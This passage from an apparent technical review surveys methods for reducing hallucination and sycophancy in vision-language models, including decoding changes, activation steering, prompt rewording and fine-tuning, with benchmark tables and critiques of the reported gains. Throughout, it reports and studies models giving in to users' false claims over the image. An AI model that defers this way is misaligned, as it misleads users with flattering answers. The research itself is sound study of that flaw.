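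With CRG, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE rose from 83.3% to 90.3% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 84.4% when they were ones that often co-occur with objects in the image. On the co-occurring questions, the model recognised more of the objects present and reported fewer of the absent ones, so the gain didn't come from a general shift towards "yes" or "no". The size of the gain is doubtful, though, because Cheng and colleagues say they used greedy decoding but their baseline scores match those Leng and colleagues obtained with sampling. Compared with Yin and colleagues' greedy results, CRG's advantage would be about three points with random objects and one with co-occurring objects.

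It is also unclear whether conflicts between the routes explain why CRG works. Weakening the text route only where it supported a word that the image opposed left inventions in 34.7% of captions. Weakening it only where it opposed a word that the image supported left them in 35.2%, and doing both left them in 34.2%. If the main problem were text overriding the image, the first change should have helped much more than the second. Weakening the text in any heads that rely heavily on it might work about as well. Testing this on randomly chosen heads of that kind would show whether the conflicts matter.

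CRG takes about 2.3 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, compared with 7.1 times for OPERA. It needs access to the model's internal values and gradients, and it can't correct an error that both routes support, as happens when the model misreads the photo and the text suggests the same wrong answer.

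## Can activation steering restore grounding?

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal values, usually in the residual stream, while the model runs. To make the vector, researchers run a model on pairs of inputs and average the differences in its internal values. A pair might be a clean photo and a noised one, or the same photo with an accurate caption and with a hallucinated one.

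$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{\ell,i} - h^{-}_{\ell,i}\right), \qquad h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \lambda v_\ell$$

Here $h^{+}_{\ell,i}$ and $h^{-}_{\ell,i}$ are the values at layer $\ell$ in the better and worse run of pair $i$. When the model answers a new question, steering adds $\lambda$ times the vector to the model's values $h_{\ell,t}$ at the chosen layers. This needs no retraining and almost no extra computation per token.

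A single average vector fails when inputs need different changes. Suppose the model's internal values have two coordinates, and only the first affects its answers. Pairs of counting questions give a difference of (2, 1), and pairs of distance questions give (−2, 1). The average is (0, 1), which helps with neither task because it doesn't change the first coordinate. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't help either, because it only changes the second coordinate more.

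### Separate vectors for different questions

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) made steering vectors from correct and incorrect answers to POPE questions. In LLaVA-1.5, applying the average vector lowered accuracy on questions about common absent objects from 80.2% to 78.4%. Using a small network, trained on other POPE questions, to predict a separate vector for each question instead raised accuracy to 83.8%.

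Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, attribute the failure of averaging to how visual tasks are arranged inside the model. They recorded LLaVA-1.5-7B's layer 16 activations on CV-Bench, which tests spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. The questions formed clusters, and matching a new question to the nearest cluster identified its task 77% of the time.

The method, MAST, divides 128 labelled examples of each task into five clusters. For each cluster it stores a typical example and a steering vector, based on the difference between that example's correct and incorrect answers. It compares a new question with all 20 stored examples, blends the vectors of the three most similar and adds the result at layer 16. A second version, MAST-PR, also predicts the task and gives more weight to the vector components that worked best for that task. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy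 in percent.

| Steering | Relation | Count | Distance | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 50.9 |
| Random vector | 59.4 | 49.5 | 27.1 | 73.3 | 52.3 |
| One average vector, best strength | 56.2 | 46.7 | 22.9 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| MAST | 79.0 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 68.0 |
| MAST-PR | 87.7 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 90.4 | 76.1 |

The gains were smaller in Qwen2-VL-7B, where MAST raised the average from 77.4% to 80.8%. On POPE, MAST improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.1 points.

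Using several clusters was essential. With one cluster per task, LLaVA-1.5's average fell to 39.5%, well below its score without steering. The evidence that the clusters need conflicting directions is weaker. Within the distance task, the five clusters' vectors were almost perpendicular (average cosine similarity 0.03), but each came from a single example, so noise could make them look unrelated even if the clusters needed similar changes.

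In another experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the distance weights to depth questions, and accuracy fell from 90.4% to 12.1%. Much of this drop could come from excessive strength rather than from using the wrong task's directions. The distance setting multiplies one component by 100, and in their tuning tests, a weight of 100 on any of the eight components cut depth accuracy to 67% or less.

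It is also unclear how much of MAST's gain comes from better use of the image. MAST scored 39.6% on distance questions, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The researchers capped answers at 16 tokens and graded them by option letter, so some of the improvement may come from more answers being in a usable form.

The vectors may also encode the answers. If the correct answer to a stored example is option A, its vector may partly steer the model towards choosing A. Matching a new question to similar examples would then work like a trained classifier. Relation accuracy reached 100% in the tuning tests with 64 clusters per task, which fits this explanation. Such a classifier would still use information about the photo in the model's internal values, but it would need labelled examples of the same kind of question.

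A control without answers supports the same conclusion. The researchers made "use the image" vectors in the most obvious way, by contrasting "Carefully ground the answer in the image" with an instruction to ignore the image. Steering with these vectors lowered average accuracy from 47.3% to 22.0%. They tested only one pair of instructions, with settings tuned for the original method, so other wordings might work.

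### Which heads and which tokens?

Some methods steer only selected attention heads. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares true and false answers about the same image to find heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B related to truthfulness, and clean and noised images to find heads related to visual perception. The largest differences were mostly in layer 30 for truthfulness and layer 31 for perception.

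The second comparison changes the text as well as the image. The clean image comes with a sentence naming objects in it, and the noised image with a sentence naming absent objects. The "perception" heads may therefore respond partly to the text.

When the model answers, the method picks one of four truthfulness vectors based on the question's meaning. It adds that vector and the perception vector to the heads with the largest differences. On four categories of MME, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 565 to 660 out of 800, and Qwen-VL's from 587 to 633. LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on COCO photos rose from 81.4% to 86.8%. ICT, an earlier steering method that doesn't choose vectors by question, scored slightly higher, at 87.4%.

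The POPE gain is probably overstated. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding for their method, but their baseline matches the results Leng and colleagues got with sampling. Jana and colleagues measured 85.1% for the same model with greedy decoding alone. Against that baseline, the gain would be less than two points.

Another choice is which tokens to steer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, measured how much removing the image changes the probability of each token in a reply. For most tokens, it made almost no difference. In "the bus is red", for example, the image matters much more for "red" than for "the". Averaging over all tokens therefore dilutes the image's effect, and steering them all by the same amount disturbs those that don't need steering.

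TLVS computes steering vectors by contrasting the model's internal values at the tokens that depend most on the image with those at the tokens that depend least. These groups probably also differ in grammar, since nouns and colours depend on the image more than words like "the". TLVS then refines the vectors by training them on replies that people have corrected. During generation, the model runs with and without the image, and TLVS steers more strongly where the two sets of next-token probabilities differ more.

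The table shows what each part adds in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns come from AMBER, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | POPE accuracy | Replies with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.1 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| Initial vectors, fixed strength | 86.8 | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| Refined vectors, fixed strength | 88.7 | 28.1 | 44.5 |
| Refined vectors, varying strength | 89.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 |

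In descriptions of AMBER images, the initial vectors lowered the rate of invented objects from 12.0% to 7.4% but hardly changed the share of replies with a hallucination. That share fell substantially only after the researchers refined the vectors with human corrections. The model mentioned fewer real objects when the steering strength was fixed than when it varied. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method cut the share of COCO captions with an invented object from 24% to 12%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 86.7% to 83.9%. POPE accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The second run makes generation take about twice as long.

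*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) describes a method that also adapts the intervention to each token, but it changes the direction as well as the strength and needs only one run.

### When should the model be steered?

BRACS, the method from Jana and colleagues, acts when the image seems to have too little influence. It monitors $h$, the average match between the current token's query and the image keys before the softmax. If $h$ is below a threshold $\tau$, BRACS adds the smallest vector that should bring it back to $\tau$:

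$$\theta = \frac{\max(0,\ \tau - h)}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $h$, the direction in the residual stream that raises $h$ fastest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\tau$ is −5, so a score of −7 needs a correction that raises it by two, and a score of −4 needs none. The calculation treats $h$ as linear in the residual stream, but LLaVA-1.5 normalises it before computing queries, so the correction probably doesn't bring the score exactly to the threshold.

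With greedy decoding, BRACS reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 47.8% to 40.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.9% to 77.3%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 46.6% to 40.8%, and the captions mentioned slightly more real objects. LLaVA-1.5's overall POPE accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but by only 0.1 points on questions about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. BRACS ran at 80% of normal speed.

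Steering at every step tested whether the threshold matters. For a photo of a parked yellow bus, the model then added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light, none of which appeared in the caption with BRACS. But BRACS isn't very selective either, since its correction stayed off in only about 16% of the steered layers on the hardest POPE questions.

It also lowered scores on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 58.2 to 54.8 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.5 to 62.8 in Qwen-VL-Chat. *AmbiSteer* (2026) warns that steering can lower the quality of a model's output or increase hallucinations, whatever behaviour it targets.

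BRACS steers more when the match with the image is poor, while TLVS does nearly the opposite and steers more when the image has a large effect on the next word. Either rule could miss a failure in conversation. If a user's claim makes the model say "blue" with or without the photo, the photo has little effect on the next word, so TLVS steers weakly. BRACS doesn't respond if a long chat only dilutes attention to the photo, because $h$ doesn't fall.

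### Can text alone supply the vector?

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made steering vectors from text alone. They gave the language model underlying a vision-language model sentences containing words for spatial relations, numbers, objects or attributes. In their most successful method, they subtracted the average activations at the other words from the average activations at these words.

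On CV-Bench's relation questions, the best such vector raised accuracy from 76.0% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-3B, from 79.3% to 83.3% in PaliGemma2-10B and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3-8B. No method improved counting by more than 3.3 points. Each test had only 150 questions, so 3.3 points is five questions. The tests also lacked a random-vector control, although random vectors changed LLaVA-1.5's scores by up to almost four points in the MAST tests.

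With the layer and strength unchanged, the same method raised scores on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, compared with one point for a written instruction. Much of this gain came from CLEVR, which asks models to count simple shapes. Without CLEVR, the average gain would be about 4.6 points. Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0% on CLEVR but gained only two points on Super-CLEVR, a harder counting test where it started with a higher score. Something other than counting ability may have lowered its original CLEVR score.

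The vectors were less task-specific than MAST would suggest, since the one for attributes also improved answers about spatial relations. Steering can also make a model report a colour that the image doesn't show. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red", taken from text, to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's preferred answer changed to orange and then to red.

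### Feeding back an early summary

Long replies pose a different problem, because the image can lose influence as the model writes. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, respond with Context Embedding Injection, or CEI. Before the reply starts, they save the final-layer residual stream at the last token of the prompt. This vector, $c$, determines the first word of the reply and serves as a summary of the image and the request. At every later step, CEI blends it into layer 10:

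$$h'_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha c$$

The simple version keeps $\alpha$ fixed. The dynamic version raises $\alpha$ when the layers are slow to settle on the most probable next tokens, which happened more often with invented objects than with real ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\alpha$ can rise to 0.25. The dynamic version runs the model twice per token, while the simple version adds only one run per reply.

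The tests allowed up to 512 tokens per reply, long enough to catch objects that models invent late in a reply. The table gives the percentage of COCO captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Model | No injection | Fixed strength | Dynamic strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 | 35.2 | 34.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.0 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

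The fixed version did almost as well as the dynamic one. These results don't include caption length or the share of real objects mentioned, so shorter or less detailed captions could explain part of the improvement. On AMBER, the dynamic version lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's replies containing a hallucination from 48.1% to 25.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only slightly, from 50.4% to 48.1%.

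It is less clear that CEI works by preserving visual information. In InstructBLIP, $c$ was more similar to the words for real objects than to those for invented ones. But $c$ is computed before the model generates its first word, and it may mainly represent the most obvious objects, which are more likely to be real. Feeding it back could keep the model from going on to mention doubtful objects without adding any information about the image.

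In a chat, if the model saves the summary $c$ after the user insists that the bus is blue, $c$ may already contain the false claim, and CEI would keep reinforcing it. A summary from the first turn would avoid this, but it might lack the details needed for a later question, as did the text that InternVL2-76B stored after a general request.

### Steering against a user's claim

Most of these tests check for invented objects or score short answers about a single image, and none includes a user who contradicts the image. The two earlier attempts to use steering when image and text conflict, one with X-ray reports and one with text-only answers, didn't improve grounding overall.

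Studies of text-only language models come closer to testing whether steering helps a model resist a user. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) steers attention heads to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* builds its steering vector from the difference in activations between a neutral question and the same question with a wrong suggestion from the user. It uses the steering strength that most increases the correct answer's margin over the suggested one. A vision-language version could build the vector from the same photo and question with and without the user's claim.

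Such a test would also need photos in which the claim is true. Suppose the user says the bus is blue, which lowers the margin of "red" over "blue" by five logits. A photo of a red bus raises the margin by four, and a photo of a blue bus lowers it by four, so the margins are −1 and −9. If steering adds three logits to both, they become 2 and −6, and the model is right about both photos. If it adds ten, they become 9 and 1, and the model answers "red" even when the bus is blue. With only the red bus in the test, both strengths would look successful, although neither changes the eight-logit difference between the two photos.

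## Which remedies work when the conversation itself misleads?

Researchers have tested most remedies on a single question about a single image. In a few trials, the misleading text comes from earlier turns or from the user. In one of these, Jiang and colleagues tested seven training-free methods on 2,000 dialogues from MM-Snowball, the benchmark of six-turn dialogues in which turns 3 to 5 assume a false detail. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025).

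Two of the methods, VCD and OPERA, appeared in earlier sections. DoLa contrasts the scores of late layers with those of earlier ones, and DeCo uses earlier layers to correct the final scores. MemVR feeds image features back into the network when the model is uncertain. RVD blends in predictions made without the dialogue history. Jiang and colleagues' CAVR combines the ideas behind MemVR and RVD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

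| Method | LLaVA-1.5, turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Qwen2.5-VL, turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.50 | 33.10 | 32.75 | 3.15 | 46.90 |
| VCD | 1.50 | 0.50 | 34.15 | 32.70 | 2.75 | 47.00 |
| OPERA | 1.40 | 0.55 | 34.50 | 32.95 | 2.90 | 46.95 |
| DoLa | 1.85 | 0.40 | 34.70 | 32.45 | 2.85 | 47.25 |
| DeCo | 1.95 | 0.60 | 35.15 | 33.00 | 3.10 | 47.50 |
| MemVR | 1.75 | 0.50 | 34.65 | 32.70 | 3.20 | 47.65 |
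| RVD | 1.45 | 0.50 | 32.95 | 32.80 | 3.30 | 47.20 |
| CAVR | 2.00 | 0.65 | 35.25 | 33.05 | 3.50 | 47.85 |

No method changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point at turns 3, 4 or 5. With CAVR, LLaVA-1.5 answered three more of the 2,000 dialogues correctly at turn 5, and Qwen2.5-VL answered seven more. Qwen2.5-VL still lost 93.2% of its turn 1 accuracy by turn 5, compared with 93.9% without CAVR. Differences this small could be due to chance, although Jiang and colleagues write that CAVR "significantly flattens the performance decay curve".

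### Why CAVR helps so little

CAVR makes two changes. During generation, it monitors the entropy of the next-token probabilities at intermediate layers. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, CAVR mixes image features into the output of that layer's feed-forward step:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{FFN}}(h) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FFN}(h) + \lambda \sum_j \phi(h \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Here $h$ is the current internal state, $v_j$ is an image token and $\phi$ gives more weight to image tokens that match $h$.

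The other change is to the final scores. CAVR computes one prediction from the full conversation, one from the image and the current question, and one from the current question alone. It then blends the logits of the first two:

$$\ell_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{no history}}, \qquad \alpha = \min(\beta\tau,\, 1)$$

The number $\tau$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions made without the history, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The more the image changes the answer to the current question, the less the history counts.

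Removing the history can't help much on this benchmark, because the question at turn 3 contains the false detail itself, and the pronoun in the question at turn 4 is unclear without the earlier turns. The small gains mean either that $\alpha$ was usually low or that the model did almost as badly without the history, in which case the history wouldn't be the main cause of the errors.

The weight $\alpha$ also doesn't measure whether the history contradicts the image. If a user has explained that "it" means the bus on the left and then asks what colour it is, the answer depends heavily on the image, so CAVR may discard the explanation. Jiang and colleagues don't test dialogues in which the history helps, as it did in the Japanese robot dialogues.

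Their ablation is also hard to reconcile with the main results. They say accuracy collapses from turn 3 onwards when they remove the image-feature step. But the full method gained at most 0.55 points at turns 3 to 5, so either the collapse was tiny or the blending step lowers accuracy on its own.

### Rewording the user's message

VCD can't cancel a user's claim because the claim appears in both of its runs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by contrasting two versions of the text. If the user writes "Is the bus red? It looks blue to me", a language model first rewrites the message as a neutral question. The vision-language model then processes both versions with the same image, and the method combines the logits:

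$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{neutral}}(y) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{leading}}(y)$$

The weight $\alpha$ grows as the two predictions diverge. The method keeps VCD's plausibility filter. It also includes a step meant to counter emotional language, but as written this step has no effect. It multiplies every token's probability by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels the change.

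The researchers added false hints to questions from existing benchmarks and tested five open models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent on the POPE questions about co-occurring objects and on RealworldQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday scenes.

| Model | POPE, no hint | False hint | With remedy | RealworldQA, no hint | False hint | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
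| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 10.7 | 51.8 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 47.7 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 42.8 |

These gains are far larger than any method achieved on MM-Snowball. Most of the improvement seems to come from the rewording. On the same POPE questions, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 10.6% with the false hint, 77.4% with rewording alone and 84.3% with the full method.

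The contrast removes the user's influence and also pushes the answer away from whatever the user suggested. Suppose the photo raises "red" over "blue" by four logits and the false claim raises "blue" over "red" by five. The margin for "red" is then 4 in the neutral version and −1 in the leading one, so with $\alpha = 1$ the contrast gives a margin of $2 \times 4 - (-1) = 9$.

Now suppose the model misreads the red bus and slightly prefers "blue", with a margin of −1. The user correctly says that the bus is red, which adds five logits and raises the margin to 4. The contrast then gives $2 \times (-1) - 4 = -6$, so the correction makes the model more confident in its mistake.

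Pushing answers away from the hint is especially useful on POPE, where there are only two possible answers and every hint in the main test is false, so the opposite of the hint is always correct. This could explain why some models did better with the remedy than on the original questions. On MME, another yes-or-no test, accuracy with the remedy was 82% with false hints and 80% without them. On RealworldQA, where a false hint rules out only one of several options, all five models still scored lower with the remedy than on the original questions.

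Zhao and colleagues also tested correct hints and report at most minor drops in accuracy. But the models answer most POPE questions correctly without any hint, so average accuracy is a poor measure of what happens on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. The remedy had little effect on neutral questions and increased processing time by about 20% to 37%. All the tests used a single message, and the researchers leave longer dialogues to future work. In a longer dialogue, rewording the latest message wouldn't remove a false claim from an earlier turn.

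### Teaching a model to hold its ground

Li and colleagues tried four remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using both the false claims and the true corrections in MM-SY. The simplest was a system message telling the model to be confident and stand up for what is right.

The supervised fine-tuning remedy adds 1,000 artificial dialogues to LLaVA's 665,000 training examples. In some dialogues the model rejects a false claim, and in others it accepts a true correction. Another remedy, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses 10,000 examples to train the model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The training-free remedy raises the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax. All figures in the table are percentages.

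| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | First answers correct | False claims accepted | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Confident system message | 84.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 |
| DPO | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Image attention raised, layers 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| Image attention raised, layers 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 |

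DPO's training objective gave equal weight to rejecting false claims and accepting true ones, but the model rejected almost all true and false claims alike. This may be because the sample replies in the appendix all reward the model for keeping its first answer and penalise it for accepting the user's.

Fine-tuning is the only remedy that clearly widened the gap between how often the model accepted true claims and how often it accepted false ones, from 4 to 17 points. The model mostly became less willing to change its answer, and didn't necessarily get better at telling true claims from false ones. The discrimination measure $d'$, used earlier for yes-or-no answers, was about 0.6 before fine-tuning and 0.5 afterwards, although the appendix's results by task imply that the fine-tuned model accepted only about 18% of false claims, which would give 0.7.

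Raising attention to the image in the late layers reduced LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of false claims by 30 percentage points, but it also reduced acceptance of true claims by 32 points. Raising it in the early layers reduced the accuracy of first answers to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. The late-layer change had a smaller effect on two other models from 2023. Acceptance of false claims fell from 38.3% to 34.3% in BLIP-2 and from 68.8% to 59.6% in InstructBLIP, which also lost eight points of accuracy on its first answers.

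### Moving attention from text to the image

*Don't Deceive Me* describes GasEraser, which also increases attention to the image but takes it from particular text tokens, the attention sinks. In selected heads of the first 16 layers, it moves 40% of the attention on these tokens to the image. It also removes attention from sinks within the image. The paper calls the selected heads vision-centric, although its published rule selects heads that give at most 60% of their attention to the image.

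The test has 1,287 multiple-choice questions. The model answers once, and the user then makes a false statement about the image. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for an alternative that prompts the model to judge whether the user's statement is correct.

| Model | First answer | After false statement | With GasEraser | Asked to judge the statement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 63.3 | 24.7 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
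| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 65.9 | 19.8 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| InternVL2-8B (2024) | 76.9 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 70.6 | 71.3 |

GasEraser recovered 48% of LLaVA-1.5's lost accuracy, but only 19% of InternVL2's. Asking the model to judge the statement, which doesn't require changing the network, worked about as well for LLaVA-1.5 and far better for the other two models. Combined with that prompt, GasEraser added at most 2.5 points.

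Choosing the heads mattered most in LLaVA-1.5, where accuracy after the false statement was only 24.9% without that step. The method identifies attention sinks by their unusually large internal values and doesn't search for the user's claim, so it may mostly free attention from uninformative tokens rather than from the misleading words.

*Don't Deceive Me* does not test cases where the user is right. So the judging prompt could work simply by making the model more likely to call any statement wrong, and GasEraser could make the model ignore corrections, as raising image attention did on MM-SY.

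### Training on misleading dialogues

Park and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B less sensitive to earlier turns. Their method, adversarial instruction tuning, inserts extra exchanges before the ordinary questions in the training data. Some of these exchanges are harmless, and others come from a search for damaging questions like the one used to build the EvalDial benchmark. The model trains only on the answers to the original questions, so it doesn't learn to produce the inserted replies.

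The table gives accuracy in percent for questions and a score for similarity to human captions in the last three rows.

| Test | Original, no earlier exchange | After adversarial exchange | Retrained, no earlier exchange | After adversarial exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 54.8 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| GQA | 55.8 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| IconQA | 48.8 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 45.0 |
| NoCaps captions | 42.1 | 35.8 | 53.3 | 52.9 |
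| Flickr-30K captions | 31.0 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| WHOOPS captions | 39.7 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

Retraining cut the average relative drop in scores after an adversarial exchange from 13.1% to 5.4% for questions and from 21.0% to 1.4% for captions. Five of the six test datasets also supplied training examples, which may account for some of the higher scores, but the method also worked on WHOOPS, which isn't among the listed training sources. However, if the researchers found the test questions by attacking the original model, those questions would naturally affect the retrained model less.

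The benefit also lasted over several turns. After four adversarial exchanges, the retrained model scored 55.2% on GQA, compared with 48.5% for the original. After four general exchanges, the retrained model did slightly worse than the original, scoring 52.6% compared with 53.4%.

The researchers had to leave the inserted replies out of the training objective, because including them reduced accuracy on IconQA without any earlier exchange to 32.8%. Retraining also lowered the dialogue's share of the sensitivity in wrong answers from 37% to 25%.

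Generating one adversarial exchange took about 50 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, or 18 seconds with a compressed model. The listed sources contain about 134,000 examples, so generating one exchange for each would take roughly 1,900 processor-hours, or 670 with the compressed model. After training, the model needs no extra computation.

Adversarial instruction tuning is the most promising of these remedies for misleading earlier turns, but the tests don't include a user who insists on a false claim. They also don't include questions that depend on the earlier dialogue, which a model trained to disregard inserted exchanges might answer less well.

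### Resistance to false claims or to all claims?

The table compares the remedies by one representative result each. Unless otherwise noted, results show percent accuracy with misleading text, before and after the remedy.

| Remedy | What it changes | Test and model | Result | Extra computation | Effect on normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVR | Internal values and final scores | MM-Snowball, turn 5; Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 3.2 → 3.5 | Up to three predictions per token | Untested when the history helps |
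| Neutral rewording with contrast | User's message and final scores | POPE with false hints; Qwen-VL (2023) | 49.0 → 85.6 | About 20% more time | Little change on neutral questions |
| Confident system message | Prompt | MM-SY; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | False claims accepted: 94.6 → 86.8 | Almost none | True corrections accepted: 98.6 → 88.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model weights | MM-SY; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | False claims accepted: 94.6 → 25.4 | Training on 665,000 examples | True corrections accepted: 98.6 → 42.1 |
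| DPO | Model weights | MM-SY; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | False claims accepted: 94.6 → 5.4 | Training on 10,000 examples | True corrections accepted: 98.6 → 1.7 |
| Late-layer attention boost | Attention scores | MM-SY; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | False claims accepted: 94.6 → 64.4 | Almost none | True corrections accepted: 98.6 → 67.0 |
| GasEraser | Attention weights | False statement in second turn; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 24.7 → 43.3 | Small, no extra run | Untested with true statements |
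| Asking the model to judge the claim | Prompt | False statement in second turn; InternVL2-8B (2024) | 33.4 → 70.6 | Almost none | Untested with true statements |
| Adversarial instruction tuning | Model weights | EvalDial, GQA; LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 49.0 → 55.6 | Up to 50 seconds per generated exchange, plus training | −1 to +2 points on ordinary questions |

The largest gains come from tests in which the misleading text is always false, so those tests don't measure whether the model still accepts true corrections. All four remedies in MM-SY also made the model reject more true corrections.

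Instructions can also backfire. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a more detailed prompt lowered CogVLM2's accuracy on the POPE questions with false hints from 57.0% to 36.1%. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found a similar problem in text-only tests of six language models. A direct instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected toward disagreement. A prompt that led the models through counterfactual reasoning brought the bias close to zero in most cases.

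The closest thing to a remedy for vision-language models from 2026 is an experiment by Islam and colleagues that restored a model's own correct reasoning. Restoring it could only help, because the model had originally answered every question correctly. Before doing the same, a chatbot would have to determine whether its earlier answer or the user's was right.

Training could instead reward resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence separately. Mohsin and Fox (2026) do this for text-only language models in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. They argue that a single reward can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores the evidence. They use GRPO with separate rewards for resisting pressure, following the supplied context, staying consistent, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. On SycophancyEval, this reduced the effect of a user suggesting an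 answer by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that form of pressure. For a vision-language model, the evidence would have to include the image.
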